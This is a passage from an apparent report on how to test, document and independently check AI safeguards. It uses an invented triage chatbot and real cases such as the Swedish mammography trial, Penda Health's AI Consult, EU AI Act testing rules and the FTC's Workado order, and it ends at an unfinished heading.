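In a supervised pilot, the chatbot talks to real callers while a nurse listens, ready to interrupt. The clinic now learns how people speak to the chatbot and how well it questions them. The clinic compares the chatbot's advice with the nurse's opinion of the same call, so there is still no group of callers who did without the chatbot. The pilot also measures the chatbot and the nurse together. If the nurse steps in before the chatbot has finished telling someone to wait, the log may show only that the caller reached help, and a careless analyst will count the call as a success. The clinic has to record what the chatbot was about to say and count the call as a miss. The nurse may also defer to a chatbot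 that sounds confident, particularly late in a shift when it has been right forty times in a row.

A pilot needs a stopping rule written before it starts. The invented clinic could stop if, within the first 200 urgent calls, the chatbot would have told nine callers to wait. A chatbot with a true miss rate of 2%, the limit, would trigger that rule about 2% of the time, while one with a true miss rate of 6% would trigger it about 85% of the time. The pilot should also pause if even one caller comes to serious harm, because the nurse was there to prevent that.

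### Before-and-after comparisons and staged release

Many organisations skip these steps, switch a safeguard on and compare the months before with the months after. Suppose the provider turns on the warning rule at ten clinics in March, and the share of urgent callers told to wait falls from 4% to 2.5%. The provider credits the rule with the whole drop of 1.5 percentage points. But at ten similar clinics that don't have the rule yet, the share falls from 4% to 3% over the same months, because the flu season ends and nurses have more time for each call. The better estimate of the rule's effect is 0.5 percentage points, a third of what the provider credited to it.

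Bad luck can produce the same illusion. A clinic with 83 urgent calls a month and a steady miss rate of 4% averages about three misses a month, but has seven or more in roughly one month in twenty. Managers tend to add safeguards after a month like that, and the next month will probably be better even if the safeguard does nothing.

Staged release partly addresses this problem by giving some sites the system later than others. Each month, the provider can compare clinics that have the system with clinics that do not, and each clinic with its own earlier results. Most providers could not install a system everywhere on one day, so they would have some sites waiting anyway.

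If clinics volunteer to get the software first, the early ones will tend to be well staffed and keen, and they might have improved without it. Drawing the order by lot removes that bias, though with only a handful of clinics, chance can still put the best ones first. The provider also has to keep the software the same throughout, or the later clinics will be testing a different product.

The rollout should move to the next stage only if the results of the current one justify it. The plan can state the miss rate at which the provider pauses the rollout and the higher rate at which it switches the system off where it is already running. The plan also has to leave enough time between stages to learn the results, but commercial pressure often shortens that time. Once every clinic has the system, there are no clinics without it left to compare against.

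### Randomised trials

Random assignment removes the bias that arises when people volunteer for a group or when some go first. If a computer randomly turns the warning rule on or off for each call, the trial can support the comparative claim that the rule lowers the miss rate. A trial that randomly assigns callers to the chatbot or to a nurse supports a different claim, that the new service is no worse than the one it replaces. A provider should decide which claim it wants to make before choosing the groups.

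Some bias can still remain. For example, a longer queue for the nurses delays callers in both groups, so comparing the groups will not reveal the delay. Assigning whole clinics or whole weeks would reveal it, but calls from the same clinic or week resemble each other, so the trial needs more calls. The analysis must keep callers who hang up on the chatbot in the chatbot's group. Otherwise the system scores better when it drives away the people it handles worst. The nurses who judge urgency should not know which group a call came from.

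Randomised trials usually have a monitoring committee, independent of the provider, that alone sees results by group before the trial ends. The committee needs a stricter threshold for stopping early when the system looks beneficial than when it looks harmful. It can also end a trial that has no realistic chance of producing an answer, so that people do not keep taking a risk for nothing.

### The Swedish mammography trial

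The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening shows how a trial's design determines which claims it can support. Gommers and colleagues reported its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software estimated the risk in each examination and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most examinations, and two read those with the highest risk.

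The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one method or the other. Their primary outcome, the result a trial's main conclusion is based on, was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings, often because a woman has found a lump. They include cancers that screening missed and cancers that grew afterwards, and they tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening.

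| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Their margin was 20% and the unfavourable end of the range was 18%, so the trial narrowly succeeded.

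Non-inferiority was the right aim because the software was replacing a safeguard, the second reader. In the interim results, radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower. A hospital that wants this reduction needs to know that it does not lead to more missed cancers. A supplier who advertised "12% fewer interval cancers" would be claiming something the trial did not establish.

Detection improved significantly, and false alarms were no more common. But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening. Some were probably dangerous tumours caught early, which is the purpose of screening, and others may never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell them apart. A similar gap is likely wherever detection is used as a proxy for harm avoided.

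The trial also had a planned safety check after about 80,000 women, when the researchers compared the AI group's detection rate with a preset minimum. The rate was 6.1 cancers per thousand women, above the minimum, so the trial continued. The check used detection because data on interval cancers would not be available for another two years. Stopping rules often have to rely on an early measure, even when the final result is based on a later one.

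To get the same kind of evidence, the hypothetical triage provider would have to show that the chatbot is not much worse than nurses, who tell 1.5% of urgent callers to wait. With a margin of half a percentage point, the trial would need more than 9,000 urgent cases in each group. Breast screening could supply such numbers because Sweden already invites whole populations and records their cancers.

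### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from Penda Health and OpenAI, studied a safeguard closer to the warning rule. Penda runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its assistant, AI Consult, used an OpenAI model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a likely serious error. The clinician made the final decision.

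The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. It compared visits to clinicians with and without the assistant over the same period, which avoids the problems of a before-and-after comparison. Independent physicians then rated the records of a sample of visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The assistant prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14.

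These large effects come from ordinary care with real patients, but two features of the trial weaken the evidence somewhat. Penda assigned the assistant by clinician rather than by patient, so the number of clinicians limits precision, and the results are much less precise than 39,849 visits would suggest. The raters also judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better on paper than it was. OpenAI also helped evaluate this use of its own model.

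The study was too small to show a benefit to patients or to rule one out. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 24,000 patients per group, before allowing for patients who share a clinician. The health non-profit PATH set up a separate randomised trial at Penda to measure patients' outcomes, and its result is worth checking before citing AI Consult as improving health.

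The rollout affected the result as much as the software did. In the early weeks, clinicians with the assistant left the final signal red in roughly 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians without it would have. Penda then used coaching, feedback and enthusiastic colleagues to encourage them to act on the warnings, and the share fell to about 20%. A trial that ended after those first weeks would have found that the safeguard hardly worked. Penda's evidence is for the assistant combined with that effort, so a clinic that buys only the software should not expect the same reduction. The invented clinic's nurses could similarly ignore transferred calls, so a trial there should record what they do with each one.

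### What Article 60 of the AI Act requires

A provider in the EU that wants to test a high-risk system on real people before release, outside a regulator's supervised sandbox, must follow Article 60 of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* records that the article has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider can therefore test a stand-alone system well over a year before the requirements for such systems apply.

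artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* prints the article's old and new wording together. The article originally covered only the stand-alone uses in Annex III, and the European Union's 2026 amendments added products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices. The invented chatbot would now be covered whether it falls under Annex III or is a medical device. Product law on testing still applies, so a triage chatbot that is a medical device may also need to follow the rules for clinical investigations. The article also leaves any required ethical review in place.

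The article covers only testing before a system goes on the market or into service. That includes a supervised pilot or a randomised trial of an unreleased chatbot, but not a staged commercial release, because the first clinics are already customers. A shadow run is harder to classify, since it takes place in the live setting but no caller receives the advice. The invented provider would be wise to ask the authority before assuming it is exempt.

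The provider writes a testing plan and submits it to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. Under the Act, the plan describes the test's objectives, methodology, monitoring, organisation and conduct, and the places, population and period it covers. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow tacit approval. A claim that the authority approved a trial may therefore mean only that it did not respond in time. A reader can check by asking for the written decision.

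The provider must register most tests in an EU database under a unique identification number. *Annex IX* of the Act lists the other entries: names and contact details of those involved, a brief description of the system and its purpose, a summary of the plan, and information on any suspension or termination. It has no entry for results, which go to the authority. Under Article 71, the public can see these entries only if the provider agrees. This makes the database much less useful than a public register of clinical trials, where outsiders can notice that a company ran three trials and published only one.

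**Consent.** Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent after receiving clear information about the test and their rights, and the consent must be dated and documented. The only exception is for law enforcement, where asking for consent would prevent the test, so emergencies are not exempt. This is a serious difficulty for the hypothetical clinic, because a man with crushing chest pain cannot weigh up an information sheet, and the clinic should not ask him to. The clinic could ask its registered patients in advance and send everyone else straight to a nurse. That protects callers, but the trial would then provide little evidence about people who never signed up, who may include many of the callers with little English. The clinic should report how many people it asked, how many agreed, and how those who agreed differed from the rest.

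**Time limit.** A test may last only as long as it needs to, up to six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. With 1,000 urgent calls a year, the invented clinic would collect 149 urgent cases in under two months, but the 972-case test would take nearly the whole extended year. Comparing the rule on and off takes about 2,280 urgent cases, which would require at least five such clinics to finish in six months, and more if some callers refuse. The limit gives providers a reason to run trials at several sites, which usually produce better evidence.

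**Withdrawal.** Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or being penalized, and can ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Work done before they leave remains valid. Deletion can still distort a result if callers who had a bad experience are the most likely to request it. The plan should specify which anonymous counts will be kept, so that the clinic can at least report how many people left each group and when.

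**Reversibility.** It must be possible to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A bank can easily reverse a loan refusal. But if the hypothetical chatbot tells a woman to wait, and she hangs up and goes to bed, the advice is reversible only while somebody can still reach her in time. The clinic would need to have her number before the chatbot says anything, and a nurse would need to check every "wait" within minutes and call the woman back if the nurse disagrees.

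The provider must report any serious incident, which includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the authority under Article 73, generally within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days for a death. The provider must also either reduce the danger immediately, suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test and promptly recall the system. These duties act as a legal stopping rule, which a single incident can trigger even if the test's statistical rules would allow it to continue.

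Suitably qualified staff must oversee the test, and vulnerable participants, such as older or disabled people, need appropriate protection. If a clinic takes part, the provider must inform it fully and sign an agreement with it on who is responsible for what. Authorities can inspect without notice, and the provider is liable under the ordinary rules for damage the test causes.

A trial that meets all these conditions is lawful but may still be uninformative, because Article 60 does not require a comparison group, a minimum number of cases or an acceptance criterion. The authority could approve a pilot with thirty callers, and the provider could complete it without an incident yet learn almost nothing about whether the system meets a 2% limit.

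### Article 60a and the rules for testing plans

The 2026 amendments also created *Article 60a*, which covers AI in products regulated by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I. These products include cars, aircraft, ships, trains and now machinery, which the amendments moved from Section A. Article 60 did not apply to them because the AI Act mostly leaves such products to their own legislation.

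Article 60a leaves it to each member state to permit tests, provided that the state first adopts a framework and notifies the Commission. The framework must require a testing plan that the provider and the authority agree on, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. It must also carry over most of Article 60, including the rules on consent, the time limit, withdrawal, incident duties and liability. It can leave out registration in the EU database and the condition that outputs be reversible. The reversibility condition is probably optional by design, since nobody can undo the braking of a car or the movement of a robot arm. But without it, participants lose the assurance that the system's mistakes can be reversed. To meet its duty to ensure "a high level of protection", a national framework should require another safeguard instead, such as a safety driver or a physical barrier.

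Article 60 also requires the Commission to specify the detailed elements of testing plans in an implementing act, a type of secondary law. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that it has done so. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government list of the rules the Commission has to make, includes the act but gives no adoption date. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* reported the Commission's plans for 2026. The headline items were procedural rules for general-purpose models, sandboxes and the AI Office's role in market surveillance, and did not include this act.

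A sandbox is a programme in which a regulator supervises and advises a provider that is developing a new system. The Commission adopted common rules for sandboxes on 10 November 2026, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), and each member state should have a sandbox by 2 August 2027. A sandbox can include testing in real-world conditions, in which case the testing plan becomes part of the sandbox plan. This may be the easier route for a small company, because participation is normally free and the regulator helps to shape the plan. At the end, the provider gets written proof and an exit report. Assessors should take these into account favourably, but neither is an approval or gives a presumption of conformity, so a supplier who says that its chatbot "passed the sandbox" is overstating the result.

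Until the Commission acts, providers outside a sandbox must base their plans on the Act's one-sentence definition, and authorities in different countries may expect different things. The hypothetical provider could reasonably structure its plan around the parts of its mitigation claim and add the stopping rules and the arrangements for phoning callers back.

### Exposing people to an unproven system

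Some people object to all live trials because they use patients, drivers or job applicants to find out whether a system is safe. Participants in a randomised trial may be given the worse option by chance, and the knowledge gained mostly benefits others. Asking for consent helps, but less so when people have few alternatives, such as a frightened caller in the middle of the night.

The usual reply is that releasing a system without a trial exposes many more people and provides much less evidence. Suppose the hypothetical provider plans to sell to 200 clinics that each receive 1,000 urgent calls a year. If the warning rule does nothing and the system misses 4% of urgent callers instead of 2%, it will miss an extra 4,000 in the first year, and nobody may notice without a comparison group. In the trial, 1,140 urgent callers would go without the rule. If the rule works, the system would tell about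 23 more of them to wait than in the group with the rule, and a nurse could phone them back.

That reply is persuasive when release is going to happen anyway, but much weaker when the provider could keep the current service. At the invented clinic, a daytime trial would move callers from nurses who do the job fairly well to a chatbot that may do it worse. At night, when the alternative is an answering machine, the same trial might leave both groups better off than before. The clinic should start at night, even though finding a nurse to supervise will be harder and more expensive.

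The reply also depends on the provider being able to learn something from the trial. A trial with too few urgent calls to detect a dangerous miss rate exposes people to the risk and lets the provider call the result encouraging. The same is true of a trial whose result cannot change the decision because the sales contracts are already signed. If replayed calls have already shown beyond reasonable doubt that the rule catches half of the dangerous errors, switching it off for some live callers is hard to defend. The provider should then keep the rule on for everyone and use the trial to compare the whole service with whatever callers have now.

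## What the evidence file must contain

Most people who rely on a test of the invented chatbot will not have watched the test and will have only the evidence file, which is the set of records that support the provider's claim. A claim is verifiable if an outsider can use those records to identify what the provider tested, repeat the test or at least re-analyse its results, and recognise a result that would refute the claim.

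A file can meet one of these conditions and fail another. The provider might name the exact release it tested but keep no transcripts, so nobody could check its count of misses. Without a written limit, a reader who counted 15 misses in a complete set of transcripts would not know whether the system had passed. For the test with 972 urgent calls, the plan should state that up to 12 misses support the 2% claim, 28 or more refute it, and any number in between leaves it unresolved.

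Repeating a test seldom gives an identical result, because a language model's replies vary. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) therefore defines reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. It suggests a baseline run with fixed random seeds and software versions, then runs under conditions closer to real use to measure how much the results change. If three replays at the invented clinic give 8, 9 and 11 misses, an outsider who finds 10 has reproduced the result, but 25 would be too far from the earlier counts.

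Re-analysis needs only the stored material. It is the only option for a live trial, because the same callers will not ring again with the same symptoms. It may also be the only option for a replay if the company behind the language model has withdrawn the version the provider tested.

### The Workado case

In 2025, a US agency used published test results to challenge a company's claim about its AI product. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The company claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate and had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

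The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, took up the case. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the model behind the tool nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published it with their test results:

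| Text in the students' tests | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Share of all texts classified correctly | 98.3% |
| Non-academic, human and AI-written | Share of all texts classified correctly (best result) | 74.5% |
| Non-academic, AI-written only | Share recognised as AI-written | 53.2% |

Workado advertised the first figure to marketers and copywriters, whose texts fell under the other two rows. The students' evidence may have been sound, but it supported only a claim about academic writing.

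The like-for-like comparison in this case is 98.3% with 74.5%. Most accounts, including the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), instead contrast 98% with 53%, which measure different things. An FTC official's statement that the product "did no better than a coin toss" is fair only for AI-written text. If the 53% and 74.5% figures for non-academic text came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model recognised about 96% of the human ones, compared with the half expected from a coin toss. The advertised accuracy was still far too high for the customers' texts.

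The FTC proposed a settlement with Workado in April 2025 and took comments until 2 June. The commissioners approved the final order 3–0, and it is dated 21 August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order imposes no fine. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company may not make claims about how well its products detect AI-generated content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" each time it makes them. The order defines this as tests, analyses, research, studies or other expert evidence that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, and that the profession generally accepts as giving accurate and reliable results. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness.

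By that standard, a good test of the invented chatbot's release 3.2 would not support an advertisement for release 4, and a score on a medical exam would not support a claim about frightened callers. The term "generally accepted" is harder to apply, because Bisconti and Galisai describe evaluation practices for AI as immature. A provider should therefore record why it chose its method and the known objections to it.

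Workado must keep its test protocols and any amendments, the reasons for its methods and metrics, the test data and their sources, and its statistical analyses, including preliminary ones. It must also document how it kept training data out of the tests and why the test data suit the expected uses. It must keep any evidence that contradicts or qualifies a claim, including customers' complaints, for five years after it last makes the claim. Other companies would do well to copy this last rule, because a file of only favourable tests can make almost any product look good.

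The order has limits as a model. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing, but the FTC declined because it considered the existing terms adequate. The FTC's earlier analysis had described a duty to post a statement about the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such provision, although one clause still refers to the missing provision by title. Workado must therefore produce its records when the FTC asks, but the order gives its customers no right to see them.

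### The records to keep

A provider can assemble the file in the order in which it does the work. For the invented clinic, the records would be:

1. **Claim and limit, with their date.** The wording of the 2% claim, the reasons for choosing 2%, and the day the provider fixed both.
2. **System version and settings.** Release 3.2, the exact version of the language model, its prompts and its call routing.
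3. **Safeguard settings.** The phrase list as it stood during the test, whether the rule was on, when nurses staffed the line, and every change with its date and author.
4. **Data and participants.** Where the calls came from, how the provider selected them, which it excluded, and who agreed or refused to take part.
5. **Procedure.** Instructions detailed enough for another team to follow without phoning the provider.
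6. **Raw outputs.** Every reply, with a log of when the rule fired and when a nurse picked up.
7. **Scoring rules.** The definitions of "urgent" and "told to wait", and each nurse's own judgement from before any discussion.
8. **Deviations.** Each departure from the plan, the reason for it, and whether anyone had seen results by then.
9. **Failures.** Every miss, and every crashed run, abandoned test and earlier test that the system did not pass.
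10. **Analysis.** The calculation itself, as code or a spreadsheet, so that a reader can rerun it.
11. **Sign-off.** Who accepted the residual risk, on what date, and over whose objections.

Anyone can fake the date of the limit by typing an earlier one into the document. The provider can prevent doubts by sending the plan to the clinic before the test. If the plan is confidential, the provider can instead send a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file and that changes if anyone alters a single character. Anyone who later receives the plan can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one the provider sent.

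Providers are most tempted to leave out the ninth item. A file that describes only the last of several tests can be accurate, but readers can't tell from it how many chances the system had to pass by luck. A numbered register of every test, opened before the first one, lets readers see when a test is missing.

The sixth item can conflict with callers' privacy because the recordings contain health details. The provider can keep the recordings in a restricted store and put only case numbers, labels and scores in the main file. A reader could then recount the misses but could not judge whether the nurses had labelled the calls correctly. Somebody outside the provider therefore still needs access to a sample of the recordings.

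NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on documenting datasets and models, advises organisations to document their work throughout a system's life and to share the task among several people. This advice also applies to evidence files. An engineer can save the phrase list in a minute on the day of the test, but may be unable to reconstruct it a year later.

### Where each record belongs

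The invented provider may need these records for a software-testing standard, the European risk management standard, the AI Act and a public description of its model. It can keep one set of records with an index. The table shows where each record fits. The third column follows the headings of CEN-CENELEC's draft, which may still change.

| Record | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 | Risk management file, prEN 18228 | AI Act, Annex IV | NIST's outline |
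|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, limit and date | Test plan: completion criteria | Criteria for acceptable risk; test plan | 2(g) and 4: metrics and why they are appropriate | Targeted performance metrics |
| System version and settings | Test environment | Test plan | 1(a) and 1(c): versions | Model version and signature |
| Safeguard settings | Test environment | Risk control | 2(e), 3 and 5: oversight and risk management | No field |
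| Data and participants | Test data requirements | Test plan | 2(g): main characteristics of the test data | Sources, sampling and consent |
| Procedure | Test plan and test procedures | Test plan | 2(g): testing procedures | Evaluation protocols |
| Raw outputs | Test execution log | Test monitoring | 2(g): test logs | No field |
| Scoring rules | Test plan: metrics | Test plan | 2(g) and 4 | Annotators and quality control |
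| Deviations | Completion report | Completion report | No separate item | No field |
| Failures | Incident reports; completion report | Completion report | 2(g): all test reports; 3: limitations | Performance limitations |
| Analysis | Completion report | Completion report; residual risk | 3: accuracy overall and for specific groups | Quantitative analyses |
| Sign-off | Document approval | Overall residual risk | 2(g): dates and signatures | No field |

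ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, part of the software-testing series, provides templates for test documents. Its completion report covers what the testers did, how they departed from the plan, whether they met the completion criteria, and which risks remain. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the final draft of the specification for testing AI systems, states that test documentation for any AI system can meet the requirements for these templates. A provider that already uses them does not need a new format, but it should add an entry on how it kept test data out of training.

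The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Item 2(g) is the most important for a mitigation claim. It covers testing procedures, test data, metrics and logs, along with "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". On a plain reading, "all" includes reports of tests that the system failed. Another item requires accuracy figures for specific groups of people, so the invented provider could not rely on an average that hides the system's accuracy for callers with little English. If the provider has not applied harmonised standards, it must describe in detail how it meets the Act's requirements. Only the quality management standard has been cited so far, so that description would have to cover risk management and accuracy.

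Annex IV does not require the provider to state when it set its limit. Article 9(8) partly fills this gap by requiring tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A provider without a dated limit will find it hard to show that it complied. The annex also has no separate heading for deviations, so a provider could complete every item without mentioning that it dropped forty calls with poor sound.

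The provider must complete the documentation before release and keep it up to date. Article 18 then requires it to keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years, but Article 19 sets a minimum of only six months for the logs that a system generates automatically in use. The invented provider could therefore still have its test report in 2036 but have deleted the call logs that would show whether the test result held in real use. It should decide before release which logs it will need for that comparison, and check that data protection law allows it to keep them.

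Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may provide the Annex IV information using a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, has published a guide to the content and retention of the documentation. Stand-alone systems on the market before 2 December 2027 generally come under these rules only if their design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The law may therefore never have required an evidence file for an older chatbot, so a clinic that buys one should ask for the file in the contract.

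**NIST's outline.** NIST's templates are the most detailed on data. They have fields for how the developer sampled the data, who labelled it, how the labels were checked, and results with confidence intervals. But they cover only datasets and models, because NIST considered the documentation of whole systems less well studied and not ready to standardise. The warning rule is outside the language model, so a provider could complete both templates without mentioning it. NIST also left the fields for further test results open and asked for suggestions by 17 October 2025. The templates are for public documents, which should omit private and proprietary information, so a completed template can summarise the evidence file but cannot replace it.

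### Weaker and stronger evidence

People often offer very different things as "evidence" for a safeguard, which the table ranks from weakest to strongest. The ranking is this report's own and does not come from a standard.

| Kind of evidence | Example from the invented clinic | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | The manager says that the rule protects callers | Everything except what the manager believes or wants others to believe |
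| A written policy | A procedure requires that calls with warning signs go to a nurse | Whether anyone follows it |
| Proof that a control is switched on | The configuration log shows the rule running all week | Whether the rule catches urgent callers |
| A test summary | One page reports 9 misses in 972 urgent calls | How the provider chose and scored the calls |
| A re-analysable test record | The file contains the plan, replies, labels and calculation | Whether another team would get the same result |
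| An independent repetition | A university hospital draws its own sample and finds 11 misses in 972 | Whether callers come to less harm |
| Measured outcomes | Fewer urgent callers reach hospital late at clinics that received the rule by lot | Whether this will continue after the next release |

The largest gap is between the third and fourth rows. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) distinguishes showing that a control exists from showing that it is adequate for the risk and works as intended in operation. A long file of policies and screenshots can make it hard to notice that nobody has tested the control.

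The ranking can mislead because it sorts evidence by kind, not quality. If the provider tested only daytime calls and an independent laboratory repeats that test, the laboratory will confirm a result that does not apply at night. A one-page summary of a well-designed test would be better evidence. Measured outcomes can also be the weakest item in the file if the provider had no comparison group.

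A provider with strong evidence still needs the weaker kinds. An excellent trial in spring does not show that the rule is still on in autumn, so the provider needs both the trial and the configuration log.

A buyer who receives only a test summary can still ask the questions Marks suggests: what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose their measurements, which assumptions affected the results, and what they did not test. A supplier with a re-analysable record can answer from its file within a day or two, so one that has to ask its marketing department probably has no such record.

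Software can collect some of this evidence continuously. In the framework that Lupo and colleagues propose, programs convert evidence from many tools into success or failure results, then combine these into an overall status for a claim, a system or an organisation. This works well for an hourly check that the warning rule is on. It works less well for the 2% claim, because each result must be either success or failure and cannot be recorded as "unresolved".

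### An assurance case for the triage chatbot

Even a complete file leaves readers to work out how a configuration log, some nurses' labels and a count of misses support a claim about safety. An assurance case explains this in a structured argument that links the claim to its evidence and states what would defeat it. Bisconti and Galisai argue that AI systems need such arguments because engineers usually cannot explain a model's inner workings well enough to prove that it is safe, and must rely on tests and statistics. They want the case to state the residual risk, and the provider to update the case whenever the model, the data or the operating conditions change.

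A short case for the invented chatbot could begin with the claim that **release 3.2, with the warning rule on, tells the caller to wait in at most 2% of urgent cases from adults, at 95% confidence.** The claim depends on four steps.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The test calls resemble future calls | The provider drew 972 urgent calls at random from two years of calls to the clinic's earlier chatbot | Callers who hung up at once left nothing to replay |
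| The labels are right | Two nurses judged every call without seeing the chatbot's advice, and a call counted as urgent if either thought so | Both nurses may overlook the same understated symptoms |
| The system rarely tells urgent callers to wait | It did so in 9 of the 972 calls, and the plan allowed 12 | A replay tests one reply, not a whole conversation |
| The clinic runs the system that the provider tested | A daily check compares the release, phrase list and routing with the test record | The check does not show how quickly a nurse answers |

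The residual risk is calculated from the results of the third step. Nine misses in 972 calls give an upper limit of about 1.6% on the miss rate, so with 1,000 urgent calls a year the clinic should expect about 9 misses and be prepared for 16. The file would have to name the clinic's medical director as the person accepting that risk.

Suppose a reader compares the dated versions of the phrase list and finds that a developer added eleven phrases two weeks before the test, all copied word for word from the test calls. The nine misses are then poor evidence about future callers. When the provider repeats the replay with the old phrase list, it counts 24 misses, which leaves the 2% claim unresolved. The discovery removes the evidence that the chatbot is safe enough, though it does not prove that the chatbot is dangerous. The reader could discover the copied phrases only because the file contained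 every version of the safeguard's settings.

### The Nimrod Review and cases written to confirm a conclusion

The best-known criticism of such arguments is *The Nimrod Review* (2009) by Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer whom the British government asked to investigate a military aircraft accident. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died.

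The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case, the form of assurance case that safety engineers use, for the Nimrod fleet only a few years before the aircraft was lost. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct and prevented the loss. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

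The criticism applies well beyond aircraft. Whoever writes an assurance case starts with the conclusion and looks for support, and usually works for a company that needs the case to succeed. The invented provider may already have signed contracts with 200 clinics before anyone writes the argument. A tidy diagram or table can make a weak case look thorough, and reviewers may check that every box contains evidence without assessing its quality.

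Defenders of assurance cases reply that the argument should record doubts and counter-evidence as carefully as support. In a method called eliminative argumentation, engineers list reasons a claim might be false and gain confidence in it only as they rule those reasons out. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and to involve the people who operate the equipment more in writing them. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would start by looking for danger.

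This reply is only partly convincing, because authors can choose doubts they know how to answer. The four doubts in the triage case are reasonable, but they omit the one that defeated it. A developer who had copied phrases from the test calls would probably not list that as a doubt. The provider should therefore ask somebody who gains nothing from the release, such as a nurse who will answer the transferred calls, to write the case against the claim. That person needs the same records as the author and enough time to read them.

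For each doubt, the file should also record whether new evidence resolved it, somebody merely argued it away, or it is still open. A reader can then look for any doubt that led the provider to change the design, tighten the limit or delay the release. If a case has gone through two years of reviews without any such change, its authors were probably writing to confirm a decision the provider had already made.

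## Who checks the evidence and with what access

The value of a check depends on who does it, what they can see, and whether they can publish an unwelcome result. In the invented clinic, the nurse who argues against the safety claim works for the provider's customer, and the provider decides which records she may read. Anyone relying on her conclusion needs to know both facts.

### Five kinds of check

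In a **self-assessment**, a provider judges its own evidence. It understands the system better than any outsider but has the most to gain from a pass. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for emergency patient triage, assess their systems' conformity without an outside body. If the invented chatbot is also a medical device, the rules for such devices may require an outside body to assess it, depending on its risk class.

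In a **customer's check**, the clinic itself examines what it is buying. Its nurses could place fifty calls and read the evidence file. They know the callers, so they can judge whether the provider's test calls were realistic. But they can see only what the contract allows, and fifty calls are too few to test a 2% limit.

In an **independent test**, someone with no stake in the sale measures how the system performs. For example, a university hospital selects its own 972 urgent calls and counts how many the system misses. The result applies to one release under stated conditions. An **audit** is broader. The auditor compares the provider's claims and working practices with set criteria, reads records, interviews staff and may repeat some tests.

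In **certification**, a certifier decides whether a product or an organisation meets a named standard and issues a certificate if it does. The certifier usually checks again at intervals and can withdraw the certificate. A buyer can read a certificate in a minute, but it leaves out how narrowly the system passed and what remained in doubt.

People use "audit" for quite different work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for outside verification of a leading AI developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for a check on a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and uses "assurance" for a check that also covers how the organisation built and runs the system.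 When a supplier advertises an audit, a buyer should ask what the auditor examined.

### Accreditation of laboratories and certifiers

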